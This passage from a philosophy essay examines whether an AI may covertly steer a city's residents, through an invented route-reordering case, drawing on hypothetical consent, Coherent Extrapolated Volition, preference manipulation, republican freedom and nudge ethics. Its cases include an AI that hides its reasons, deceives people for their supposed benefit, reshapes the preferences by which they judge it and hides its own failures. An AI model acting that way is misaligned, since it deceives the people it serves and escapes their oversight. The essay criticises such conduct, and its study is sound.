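The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, discussing Rawls in the 1970s, objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". If a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he discovered that it was valuable, the buyer is still not entitled to take it for $100 on Wednesday. By Dworkin's reasoning, the residents did not consent to being steered, even if they would have agreed had somebody asked them.

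What people would have agreed to can still be evidence that the terms are fair. Sometimes it is also the best guide available, as when surgeons operate on an unconscious accident victim, but they rely on it because they cannot ask her. The city's operator could ask residents about the policy, and in version 1 it has decided not to. A husband who forges his wife's signature does not have her consent, even if he is right that she would have signed.

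Predicting accurately that people would consent does little to replace their actual consent. Suppose an AI predicts that all of a city's million residents would agree to be steered, and it is right about 99% of them. It is wrong about the other 10,000, who cannot correct it because they don't know it has made a prediction. The remaining 990,000 would have agreed if asked, but they have not made that decision either.

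### What people would want if they knew more

The sage of chapter 49 has no procedure for finding out what the people want. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes one for a superintelligence. It would work out what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together, then act where those wishes agreed. This goes well beyond ordinary hypothetical consent, because the people whose agreement counts are wiser than anyone who exists.

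Yudkowsky starts with a case in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help much. A friend could tell him, let him look inside, or hand him box B. The friend could also quietly move the diamond into box A, an option Yudkowsky lists without comment. Fred would then get the box he asked for and the diamond he wanted, and would never learn that he had guessed wrong.

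Few people would mind the swap, because Fred's wish is so plain. Cases become harder as the extrapolated wish gets further from anything the person would recognise, which Yudkowsky calls distance. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once someone explained. At a medium distance, he would need a long education first, and at a long distance he would find his supposed wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks people should keep to short distances with one another, because they extrapolate badly and are too fond of meddling. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He thinks a superintelligence needs different precautions. For example, he suggests it should require much stronger agreement to push humanity towards something than to prevent something.

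Yudkowsky argues in its defence that the alternatives are worse. Programmers who wrote their own morals into an AI would lock in their own mistakes for everyone, and following people's present wishes would do the same on a larger scale. He imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and if Americans of 1800 had had a veto over the future, they would have used it against some of the best things in it. If humanity would on reflection reject the arrangement, the AI is supposed to replace itself or shut down. In a mailing-list post from the same period, Yudkowsky described the AI as humanity's decision taking effect, not as an independent agent trying to satisfy an external collective volition.

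No actual person has decided anything under this arrangement, even though it sounds like self-government. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, writing that the extrapolated volition would have no moral authority and that people would have no duty to change their minds to match it. Complete silence might be a suitable reply to someone who disagreed, he thinks, because he suspects that an AI that argued with people, or even showed them its reasoning, would stop them from working out their own philosophy. He wants one that will "shut up and help", though he hopes people could still learn its rules, so it would mainly be hiding its reasons. He compares the help to emergency first aid, which normally ends when the patient wakes up and can speak for herself, but the people this AI helped would be awake the whole time.

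Critics doubt that humanity's wishes would agree. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that an AI must help it discover. Yudkowsky had allowed for this by proposing that the AI should fail visibly and safely if the wishes turned out too chaotic. So the objection may show only that the proposal is useless rather than dangerous, as long as the AI can recognise when the wishes are too chaotic.

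*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a pattern in a simulated grid will die out. Through learning, the scientist gained new desires as well as better ways to satisfy old ones. If an AI extrapolated the hunter-gatherer's desires until he cared about grids, it would be unclear whose wish it was granting.

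*Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations, objects that an AI guided by extrapolated wishes would deceive people for their benefit if it concluded that an idealised humanity would endorse doing so. The paper would therefore include honesty in a set of minimum standards that no extrapolated wish can override. This would rule out some deceptions that everyone really would be glad of, but the people being deceived cannot check whether theirs is such a case.

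### Approval afterwards

The operator could instead steer first and ask later. Residents who learned the truth after a year and were glad might have no complaint left. People accept surprise parties on these terms. A friend who learns that everyone lied to her for a week usually forgives them, but forgiving a lie is different from having permitted it. Her approval also means something because the lies did not make her like parties, whereas steering can change the preferences by which people later judge it.

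*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant aims to maximise her future satisfaction and finds that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling happy about it. She endorses what the assistant did, although it would have horrified her at the start.

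They work out a similar case in numbers. At each step, an AI can leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob as he is now gives +10 to being left alone and −100 to being shown the theories. Converted Bob gives −100 to being left alone and +100 to being shown them. Over three steps, the totals depend on which Bob does the scoring:

| Who scores | Leave Bob alone | Show him the theories |
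|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

An AI that serves Bob's initial preferences leaves him alone, while one that tries to please him at each step, or at the end, converts him. If he is left alone, he rates that outcome 30 and conversion −300. If he is converted, he rates conversion 300 and being left alone −300. Because he would approve either way, his approval cannot show that the AI treated him well, a problem called circular endorsement. Carroll and colleagues say that judging by final preferences gives an AI "carte blanche" to influence people. They compare it to the common practice of training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which can reward flattery.

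Later approval may sometimes count. In another of their examples, Diana is lying on the couch scrolling through her phone, too tired to want any encouragement from her AI trainer. If it nudges her into exercising anyway, she feels energetic and is glad it did. The numbers are the same as Bob's, but many people would side with the energetic Diana and against the converted Bob. The difference must be something not reflected in the numbers, such as whether Bob's new beliefs are true, or whether Diana had long wanted to exercise more.

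There is some evidence that AI systems can change people's values without their noticing. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations with a persuasive chatbot lastingly shifted people's moral values. Participants found this chatbot about as likable and convincing as a neutral one, which the researchers take as a sign that they were largely unaware of the attempt. This inference is a little loose, since people can notice persuasion without rating it highly, but the participants' own impressions would still have been a poor guide to whether they had been influenced.

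The same difficulty affects attempts to measure harm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, counts a changed view as genuine learning, rather than a distortion of the user's values, if the user reflected on the AI's perspective, integrated it thoughtfully and feels that the new view is authentically her own. This rule would catch clumsy influence, which people tend to regret, but very skilful influence could pass as learning because it would also produce the feeling of authenticity.

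An AI might avoid the circle by always serving the preferences people started with, but if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the AI, it will keep him one, even steering him back if he begins to doubt. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that anchoring people to their current values could deprive them of experiences that often change values. Carroll and colleagues also propose a stricter standard, on which an AI may influence someone only if every set of preferences she could come to have rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. For both Bob and Diana, only doing nothing meets this standard. The researchers compare eight standards in all and find that each either permits influence people would object to or forbids nearly everything. Yudkowsky faced the same circle, because his AI would shape the future people whose wishes it consulted,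 and he admitted that he was still working on how to stop this from repeating endlessly.

Later work has mostly moved away from asking which preferences to satisfy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences should not be the basic standard, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that designers measure and limit how AI systems influence the way people form preferences. This seems right, but designers would still need to decide which influences to allow.

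In the city, the operator could test whether steering causes drivers' approval by leaving some residents unsteered, explaining the whole policy to them, and asking what they think. After a year of quiet roads, steered drivers may approve because they have come to like quiet roads. If unsteered drivers also approve, the steering did not cause their approval. This check leans towards caution because unsteered people may reject something they would later approve of, as the tired Diana would vote against the trainer. It also has to start before the steering does, when the operator might as well ask every resident.

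### Agreeing to a policy in advance

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) found that people cooperated less with a machine once they knew it was one. They argue that the people who deal with such machines must decide whether to let them pass as human, since anything else would violate people's autonomy and dignity. But a machine can't ask its partner for permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a machine. People would instead have to agree to a general policy of letting machines deceive them in some circumstances, without giving consent each time.

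They compare this with orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen so that the jury's prejudices cannot affect its choice. The comparison is weaker than it looks, as they partly acknowledge, because the jurors can see the screen and know at every audition what it hides. Someone talking to a disguised machine believes she is talking to a person. A drug trial is a closer model for the city. Patients agree that they may get either the drug or a placebo and will not be told which until the trial ends. They understand what they will not know and why, and they can leave.

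The city's operator could ask each resident to sign something like this: "For one year, the assistant may change the order of my travel and shopping suggestions to reduce road deaths. This may make a trip up to three minutes longer. The assistant will not tell me when it does this. I can leave at any time and keep an assistant that is otherwise just as good."

The agreement has a specific scope because a resident could not understand what she was authorising if it covered "anything for your benefit". It excludes the news, which the assistant reorders in the original example, because an assistant that selects what people read could also select what they read about it, and so influence whether they renew. It states the aim because the same reordering could serve an insurer. It expires after a year so that a resident who forgets about it is not bound for life. A major update to the AI should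 probably end it sooner, since she agreed to be steered by a particular system. The promise of an equally good assistant if she declines leaves her free to refuse, unlike the passenger in Hume's example, who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

Withdrawing consent can be difficult. In another version of Alice's story, she tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that and order her a burger. She may have changed her mind, or this may be the very temptation she wanted help resisting. She could have settled this beforehand, for instance by saying that a change of mind takes effect after a day. The city's residents have not asked anyone to hold them to their decision, so they should be able to leave at once, but they need some reason to think about leaving. The operator could send each of them a list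 of last month's steered trips and the minutes lost, which would arrive too late to interfere with the steering. The nurse whose manager has warned her about lateness would then learn of the delays in time to act.

### Those who refuse

If 100,000 of the million residents refuse to sign and the benefit falls in proportion, the steering saves nine lives a year instead of ten. One life a year is a real loss, but asking for consent would be pointless if the operator overrode refusals to prevent that loss.

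The steering still affects people who refuse it, because the assistant sends other people's cars past their houses and away from their shops. A single operator that redirects thousands of drivers is doing something closer to moving a bus route than to driving down a public road, which ordinarily requires no stranger's permission. People who live along a bus route expect a say in it even if they never take the bus. The steering affects children and visitors in the same way, and they never had the chance to refuse.

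Some steering has to apply to everyone. A city has one set of traffic lights, so an AI that timed them to discourage speeding would steer every driver. Residents could vote on it, but those who lost would not have consented. Hume made this point about England's revolution of 1688, which a majority of seven hundred men decided for nearly ten million people. According to *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), the same worry applies to AI generally, because an AI's built-in norms can subject users to standards they do not hold. If that amounts to coercion, the main coercer is whoever set the norms, with the AI as the means.

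Extrapolating everyone's wishes does not remove the problem either. Yudkowsky conceded that if the extrapolated wishes of 80% of humanity formed one bloc, that bloc might disenfranchise the other 20%. When a libertarian questioner objected, Yudkowsky replied that people sometimes affect one another without consent and that this may not be so terrible. He would not write a bill of rights into the AI because he thought that would amount to the programmers taking over the world, though he guessed that humanity's extrapolated wishes would add one. The most he would allow was a "Last Judge", someone who looks at the predicted outcome and can only switch the AI off before that outcome takes effect.

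He is surely right that nobody can live among other people and be affected only by what they have agreed to. But a resident who voted against the traffic-light scheme has not permitted it, and neither has her wiser, extrapolated self. If the scheme is still legitimate, that must be because of how the city decided on it and what she can do to challenge it.

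## Accountability, authority and the objection to a kind master

A resident who loses a vote on traffic lights can still complain to the council, take it to court or campaign against it at the next election. In version 1 of the invented city, where the operator tells nobody, she can do none of this. Republican philosophers think she needs these options even if the operator is wise and kind, and they argue for this from the case of a slave whose master is kind.

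### A master who never interferes

Roman republicans considered a slave unfree even if he had a kind master and could spend every day as he liked. Philip Pettit (2024) explains why in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*. Such a slave does as he likes only because his master lets him. Pettit calls this domination. A person is dominated when someone else can interfere with her choices at will, whether or not they ever do.

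The liberal philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared a free choice to a row of open doors. He argued that every door must be open, including those a person doesn't want to use, since otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut them.

Slaves usually know they have a master. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, notes that a slave will adapt to what his master wants, so the master can control him without interfering. Residents don't adapt this way to an unnoticed AI, because they don't flatter or fear an operator they have never heard of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003) asks readers to think how it feels to depend on other people's decisions with no recourse against them, but residents in version 1 don't have that feeling.

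However, Pettit's theory doesn't depend on how people feel. People pass his "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Someone with good reason to be afraid fails even if she is too defiant to feel fear, and presumably also if she knows too little to feel it.

Pettit counts three things as interference: removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, and misrepresenting it. The city's assistant does neither of the first two. In version 1 it may misrepresent the options, since drivers assume the top route is the quickest. In version 2, where the policy is public, a resident who has read it is not misled. But in either version the operator could drop the fast route from the list or bury a news story about itself. If nobody can stop the operator from doing this, residents live under domination in both versions.

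Pettit wants people to control their rulers through courts, elections, independent media and bodies such as a statistics office. He proposes a "tough-luck test" for whether they have enough control. Every law disappoints somebody, and that person should have reason to think she was merely unlucky, because the law came from a process in which she had an equal share and not from a will hostile or indifferent to her. In version 1, the nurse whose manager has warned her about lateness would pass this test only if it were enough for her to believe she was unlucky. She does believe it, because she blames the traffic, but she has no good reason to, since somebody decided to send her the long way round.

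### Possible interference is everywhere

If the mere possibility of interference takes away freedom, it seems that nobody has ever been free, because any strong neighbour could knock a person down and any large group could gang up on her. Pettit answers that domination comes in degrees, depending partly on how difficult or dangerous it would be to interfere. The neighbour, for example, would risk arrest.

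The police, and the state behind them, then need checking too. The philosopher Thomas Simpson has objected that a people strong enough to check the state could also turn on any one of its members. Pettit replies that such a people could win general support only for complaints against the government. This seems optimistic, since majorities have often united to persecute minorities.

Lazar therefore defines liberty as protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it, without requiring that interference be impossible. His definition and Pettit's can give opposite results. Suppose a kind operator whom nobody can check has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of wronging residents, while a clumsier one supervised by the courts has a 1 in 100 chance. Residents are freer under the kind operator by Lazar's definition, but freer under the clumsy one by Pettit's. Lazar would still object to the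 kind operator, but on grounds of equality and collective self-government, which he treats as separate from liberty.

Lazar's approach explains more clearly what is wrong in each case. It also requires a figure for how likely the decision process is to be unreliable, which residents in version 1 do not have. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he argues that people who don't know how others make decisions about them must assume a substantial chance that the process is unreliable.

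Even if training had made an AI unable to wrong anyone, the residents would still have a master, because the operator could retrain it. The AI itself would be less like a kind master. Pettit allows that a person has less power to interfere if she finds interfering uncongenial, and this AI might find it impossible.

### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz was more willing to accept rulers who know best. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. Under his "service conception", one person normally has authority over another when two conditions are met. The second person must act better on the reasons she already has by treating the first's directives as binding than by following those reasons directly. The matter must also be one where acting rightly is more important than deciding for oneself.

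*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. Members want the club to run well, and the board has weighed the risks and benefits of slides, so a member who obeys will probably serve the club better than one who decides for herself. The board's rule replaces the member's own reasons for and against slides, much as a judge's verdict replaces the arguments of the two sides.

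The city's assistant might not meet Raz's standard even if it gave orders. Suppose that each resident makes 100 steered trips a year and loses two minutes on each. She gives up 200 minutes to lower her yearly risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. For each life saved, residents together give up 20 million minutes, or about 38 years, which is roughly what a person killed in middle age loses. Losing time in a car is much less bad than losing it to death, so the trade is probably a good one, but sensible people could disagree. Placani adds that there may be no common measure for weighing acting rightly against deciding for oneself.

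The larger difficulty is that the assistant in version 1 gives no directives, so residents have nothing to accept as binding. They may well act better on their own reasons, but Kirby (2017) points out in *The Service Conception* that manipulation or fear of punishment can have the same effect. On one reading of Raz, authority is a tool that people use through their own judgement, as they use advice. Kirby quotes Raz's statement that "to exist authorities must be knowable".

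Elsewhere, Raz says that a government can bind people who will never accept its justification, and that their consent would add almost nothing. Kirby concludes that Raz can't hold both views. The second view doesn't support unnoticed rule, because the people Raz has in mind know the law and disagree with it. He gives up the requirement that they believe in the government's authority, but he doesn't suggest that a government could bind people by laws it never told them about.

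An AI could acquire authority of Raz's kind by giving instructions openly, such as by telling drivers to avoid a junction because of ice. If its record showed that people who followed such instructions had fewer crashes, drivers would have good reason to obey. Its authority would extend to little beyond icy junctions. It may be more important for people to decide for themselves what to read or whom to marry.

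Some critics think that even this gives competence too much weight. A nervous driver might drive better if she obeyed her brother in the passenger seat, but that doesn't give him a right to order her about. Star and Delmas, in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, discuss Stephen Darwall's rival "second-personal" account, in which authority depends on one person's standing to make demands of another. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* that Raz's test fails to identify when a democracy's authority is legitimate.

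### Power without orders

A ruler who issues no directives may have a great deal of power but no authority in Raz's sense. Using such power isn't necessarily wrong. An engineer who builds a speed hump also slows drivers without giving orders. But the power still needs a justification, and that justification can't be people's duty to obey.

The ruler's authority can't come from people's belief in him either. Weber sorted rulers by the grounds on which people accept them: long tradition, an extraordinary personality, or appointment under the law. People can't accept a ruler on any of these grounds if they don't notice him. Residents may trust the assistant to suggest good routes, but that isn't the same as believing it may govern them. Weber's rulers needed such beliefs because obedience based only on fear or advantage is unreliable. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) raises similar concerns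 about compliance that depends on surveillance and force, and about how people subject to opaque AI systems could see them as legitimate. An unnoticed ruler can do without obedience, so he loses little if nobody believes he may rule. Whether he has a moral right to rule is a separate question.

Lazar would ask what the power is for, how its holder uses it, and who holds it. Most praise for AI that follows good values concerns only the first question. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), the lecture in which he imagined Pre-Emptopolis, he uses Facebook's Oversight Board to show that power can be acceptable on some of these questions but not others. The board reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Its rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures careful, but Facebook created it unilaterally. Lazar therefore thinks the board has no right to govern, because that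 right must come from the community through democratic procedures. Such a right would give people a duty not to resist being governed, which makes sense even where there are no orders to obey.

Lazar argues that a community can't grant this right in secret. In his example, a town lets a computer choose 100 litter constables at random without keeping a record. The next day, a stranger tells someone to pick up a can she didn't drop. He is a constable, but neither can show it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him authority over her.

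The example is weaker when applied to steering, because the assistant never tells anyone to pick up a can, and residents have no need to see its badge. Lazar's comparison with consent is a better argument. People must be able to withdraw their authorisation, and they can't do that if they can't tell what the people they authorised are doing. He requires only that a reasonably competent citizen could find out whether the system as a whole operates within its limits, not that every decision be explained. A version 2 that the council had approved could pass this test, while version 1 could not.

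Law has some of this openness built in. People have to know a law before they can choose to follow it, and they can break it publicly in protest. Lazar calls these law's "accidental virtues" because legislators get them without trying. He compares this to insurance, where lucky people subsidise unlucky ones only because nobody can predict who will be which. Steering works without being announced and gives people no rule to break, so anyone who wants it to have these virtues must add them deliberately.

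### Seeing that one counts as an equal

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that equality requires institutions to treat people as equals in a way those people can see. People disagree about what equal treatment requires, and everyone's judgement leans towards the interests and experiences they know best. A ruler who sincerely tries to treat everyone equally will therefore tend to favour people like himself. The people who lose out can't tell whether he made an honest mistake or holds them in contempt. Christiano thinks democracy answers this problem, because everyone can see that each person has one vote, even when they agree on little else.

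Suppose the assistant sends 3,000 extra cars a day through the east of the city and none through the west. There may be a fair reason, such as wider streets in the east, but in version 1 residents there can't check whether that is why. The operator may also have thought harder about the streets where its own staff live. Christiano requires only that people could check with reasonable effort, not that everyone does.

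Lazar goes further and claims that people who can't tell whether others are treating them as equals are not being treated as equals. This seems too strong. A mother who divides her estate equally in a sealed will has treated her children equally before they read it. But until then they have to take it on trust, and if she had left one of them out, he couldn't have objected while she was alive.

In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville warned of an "immense and tutelary power" that is mild, far-sighted and visible to the people it governs. It looks after their pleasures and manages their affairs like a parent, but keeps them in childhood instead of preparing them for adulthood. It seldom forces anyone to act. Instead, it covers society with small, complicated rules until people lose the habit of deciding for themselves. They console themselves with the thought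 that they elected their guardian.

So openness and elections are not enough for Tocqueville. A fully public assistant that arranged everyone's travel, meals and friendships would still worry him. Unnoticed steering might even do less damage of this kind, because people who believe they are running their own lives may keep trying to. But it also lacks the small annoyances of the rules Tocqueville described, and those annoyances might eventually have made people rebel.

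### If the results are good

Instrumentalists think power is justified by its good results. Richard Arneson, for example, denies that anyone has a right to share in power over other people apart from the good that comes of it. On this view, concern about visibility is hard to defend when lives are at stake. Suppose again that the secret policy saves ten lives a year, against six for the public one, and shares out the delays more fairly. Residents lose only some knowledge, and most of them would never have read the policy anyway. Under the public policy, four more people would die each year so that the others could have that knowledge.

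An instrumentalist can also reject the comparison with slavery. Real masters were rarely kind for long, which is reason enough to abolish slavery. Lazar says that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator just because he is a dictator. For the instrumentalist, that depends on who would replace him and whether more people would die as a result.

This is a strong reply, and it shows that visibility can't have unlimited value. But four deaths among a million people add 4 in a million to each resident's yearly risk of dying, roughly what a long driving holiday might add. People accept such risks for things they care about, and some would accept this one to know who is steering them, though the operator has assumed they wouldn't.

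How much the process matters also varies with the decision. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, suggests that a cancer patient may care only whether a diagnosis is accurate. A person on trial has reason to want a human judge even if a machine would be less biased, because the machine is not a fellow citizen and nobody can hold it to account as they could a judge. Choosing a safe route for one driver resembles the diagnosis, but deciding which district gets the traffic is closer to the trial because it settles who must bear a burden for others. Tasioulas also thinks people have to take part in making their lives good. He objects to equating a good life with an end state such as pleasure, which a government could produce by putting a happiness drug in the water supply.

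A committed instrumentalist can reject these values or count them among the results. She can less easily dismiss the need to know what the results are, and in her example she assumes that they are good and will stay good.

### How mistakes come to light

Even someone who cares only about results has a reason to object to unnoticed rule:

1. Every ruler makes mistakes, and a ruler's aims can change.
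2. Some of these mistakes and changes come to light only because the people affected complain.
3. People complain about a ruler's decision only if they know or suspect that somebody made one.
4. Unnoticed rule therefore removes some of the complaints that would have exposed its mistakes and changed aims.
5. So its results are likely to get worse, or to stay bad for longer, than those of an otherwise similar ruler whom people can notice.

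Australia's "Robodebt" scandal supports the second premise. An automated system sent thousands of people notices to repay welfare benefits, and many of the notices were wrong. Lazar recounts that a class action revealed the system had been averaging people's incomes, which it should not have done. The victims could sue because they had letters demanding money. If the system had quietly reduced their future payments slightly, many might never have known there was anything to dispute.

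The operator could reply that it can rely on statistics instead of complaints. For road deaths, this is partly right, because the change in each resident's risk is too small for anyone to complain about. But statistics are slow too. If deaths average 30 a year, the yearly count will vary by about 5 or 6 (the square root of 30) through chance alone. If a fault caused 3 extra deaths a year, the total excess would take about 13 years to reach twice the variation expected by chance.

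Complaints are most useful for harms that the operator doesn't measure. The operator counts deaths, and perhaps minutes, but not the warnings the nurse gets at work or the sales lost by a bakery that drivers no longer pass. An AI might detect some of these effects from people's behaviour, such as the nurse leaving home earlier, but it would still have to guess why. It also couldn't learn from her behaviour that she would object to the whole policy, because she doesn't know the policy exists.

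Statistics are least useful when the operator's own aims change. Suppose a new owner starts steering drivers past shops that pay for the traffic, and deaths stay at 30. Only people who work for the new owner could see this in the data. In version 2, a journalist could compare the routes with the published policy, and the bakery would know whom to ask.

Unnoticed rule might still do no worse overall than visible rule. A very able AI might make so few mistakes that the lack of complaints hardly mattered, and visible rulers also ignore complaints. But the AI's ability would have to make up for the missing complaints, and residents would have no way of knowing whether it had.

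A Daoist could answer that people notice failure without having to look for it. In chapter 17 of the *Daodejing*, people barely notice the best ruler, but they do notice one they fear or despise. Similarly, in the *Zhuangzi*, a person forgets her feet when her shoes fit. She doesn't need to keep checking the shoes, because she will feel it when they pinch.

The alarm works for shoes because the foot hurts and the shoe is obviously the cause. But a person whose shoes give her a bad back may blame her mattress for years. Many of the city's possible failures would be similarly hard to trace, and drivers would blame extra crashes on the weather or one another. The people of chapter 17 at least know that they have a ruler, so they know whom to despise when things go wrong. In version 1, people would first have to discover that an AI was steering them, and an AI that is good at steering unnoticed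 may be just as good at hiding its failures.

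## Nudging and the line between help and manipulation

Organisations could steer people without their noticing long before AI, often with just a form. Suppose a firm offers a pension to 100 new employees. If they have to tick a box to join, 50 join. If the firm enrols everyone and lets them tick a box to leave, 85 stay in. The pension is the same and ticking a box takes seconds, but changing the default, the outcome people get by doing nothing, has changed what 35 people do with their wages. These numbers are invented, but real defaults can have effects this large.

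In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend using such influences to help people get what they themselves would judge best. They argue that the form has to present the options in some way, and that people who dislike the default can easily opt out. They also say governments should use only methods they could defend in public.

### Testing Thaler and Sunstein's defence

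Either default will influence somebody, but the firm could avoid having a default by making every new employee tick yes or no. Thaler and Sunstein recommend something like this for organ donation, where officials could ask everyone who applies for a driving licence to choose.

Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge covers unintended influences as well as deliberate ones. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (Hansen and Jespersen, 2013) argues that people who intervene to change behaviour take on responsibilities that accidental influences do not involve. A firm that enrols its staff in a scheme because it expects them never to fill in the opt-out form is responsible for the result, even if the result is good.

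Leaving takes only a few seconds, but the default works because people put off filling in forms, and this also keeps them from leaving. Some of the 35 had always meant to save, while others would rather have had the money now and never got round to saying so. The firm can't tell from its enrolment figures how many are in each group. Hansen and Jespersen argue more generally that planners use nudges precisely where people tend not to exercise their freedom to choose otherwise.

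People can sometimes resist a nudge they have not noticed. *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* (De Marco and Douglas, 2023) concludes that the link between noticing and resisting is weak at best. A student who came to the canteen for cake will walk past the fruit at the front without wondering who put it there. The nurse in the invented city, who must not be late, is less able to resist. She wants the fastest route and takes the one at the top of the list because she assumes it is the fastest. So not noticing a nudge seems to matter most when the nudge depends on a false assumption.

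Thaler and Sunstein call their last condition the publicity principle, after Rawls. It bars a government from any policy it would not be "able or willing to defend publicly to its own citizens". The practical reason is that exposure would embarrass the government. The more important reason is that a government that could not defend its methods would be disrespecting its citizens by treating them as tools.

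Like Kant's test, the publicity principle is hypothetical. Version 1, where the city's operator tells nobody, passes if the operator would be willing to defend the policy once a journalist found out. Thaler and Sunstein want more than the principle requires. As Bovens points out, they object even to announced subliminal images, because nobody can monitor them. That objection also applies to much of what the city's assistant does.

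### Whether people could notice

Bovens's requirement that an attentive person could unmask each nudge is mainly meant to protect minorities. A majority may elect a government that promises to nudge, but people who voted against it should still be able to spot and resist its nudges.

His conjecture that nudges "work best in the dark" comes from a view about why they work. People buying a new car will often add an expensive radio that they would never dream of buying the next day. Once somebody points this out, they usually try to be more consistent. They had been acting on something they don't regard as a reason, and they stop when they see it. (Most experiments have not borne the conjecture out, though Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, finds serious limits in their methods.)

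Bovens also distinguishes nudges by the problem they are meant to solve. Some people don't know enough about pensions, put off the paperwork, or spend money they meant to save. Others would happily donate their organs but feel too queasy to think about it. In all these cases a nudge can bring people's actions into line with what they want overall. He is more worried about nudging someone who has good reason to think she is an exception to the usual pattern, or someone who would lose out for other people's benefit. The city's steering partly does the latter, since it delays drivers to protect cyclists, so the operator can't always say that it is helping drivers do what they already wanted to do. Bovens does allow that people have fewer qualms about a nudge when the problem is urgent, as road deaths are.

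Hansen and Jespersen classify nudges by whether they work on automatic behaviour or on deliberate choice, and by whether the person can work out from the nudge itself what it is for and how it works. This gives four kinds:

- Footprints painted on the pavement lead to a litter bin. They prompt a deliberate choice, and anyone can see their purpose.
- A photograph of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet produces disgust automatically, but the smoker can easily tell why it is there.
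- A canteen makes its standard portions smaller. Diners automatically eat less, and few of them realise why.
- A surgeon quotes the chance of surviving an operation instead of the chance of dying. The patient chooses deliberately, without noticing that the wording has influenced her.

Hansen and Jespersen think the charge of manipulation applies to nudges whose purpose and method people can't work out. They also think Bovens exaggerates how much openness weakens nudges, because it does so mainly when people dislike the purpose. For example, some public toilets have a picture of a fly in the urinal to improve men's aim. A man who recognises the nudge and resents it may urinate on the wall instead, but most men don't mind aiming at the fly.

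It is still unclear how attentive people need to be. Ivanković and Engelen reject a standard low enough for everyone to meet without effort, because it would rule out many helpful nudges. They also reject training everyone to spot every influence, because careful thinkers still fall for the surgeon's wording and people who noticed everything would have little attention left for anything else. Their ideal citizen is usually inattentive but can look closely when a nudge is steering her towards something she doesn't want. This would require some basic teaching about nudges, a public register of the ones the government uses, open debate about their aims, and enough experts to raise the alarm. The government would also have to limit the number of nudges and keep each one similar wherever it appears, so that people could recognise it from the register.

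The philosopher Andreas Schmidt argues that nudging need not put citizens under alien control if it is suitably transparent and they control it democratically. He counts a nudge as transparent if an attentive person could detect it with reasonable effort.

Ivanković and Engelen rely partly on psychological evidence that people with strong, settled preferences tend to notice when something pushes against those preferences. This may be too optimistic in the city example, because the nurse strongly prefers to arrive on time but can't tell a slow route from a slow evening on the roads.

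### Hidden, truthful and beneficial

Philosophers disagree about whether influence that is hidden but truthful and good for the person counts as manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, quotes their explanation that people are not consciously aware of such influence and could not easily become aware of it if they tried.

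In one example from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, a martini lover who worries about gaining weight plans an evening of drinking, though she agrees that she shouldn't. Her friends share articles about the calories in alcohol where they know she will see them, and she decides not to drink. The articles are accurate, and she thinks she made the better choice. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum still say that her friends manipulated her, because they worked their own plan into her decision without her knowledge. They think manipulation can sometimes be justified, for example to rescue a kidnapping victim, but that it is still manipulation.

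Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In an example he borrows, Janice's father keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. She can see exactly what he is doing, but feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Klenk also finds it odd to say that a salesman who plays on a buyer's pride isn't manipulating him if the buyer sees through it. This argument seems weaker, since one can say that the salesman tried to manipulate the buyer and failed.

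Klenk himself sees manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do something and chooses a method without caring whether it shows her any reasons to do it, though he may care a great deal about her. Parents and well-meaning planners often have good reasons in mind but use whatever works, so Klenk counts this as manipulation too. He suspects that it is often permissible, at least when parents do it to young children.

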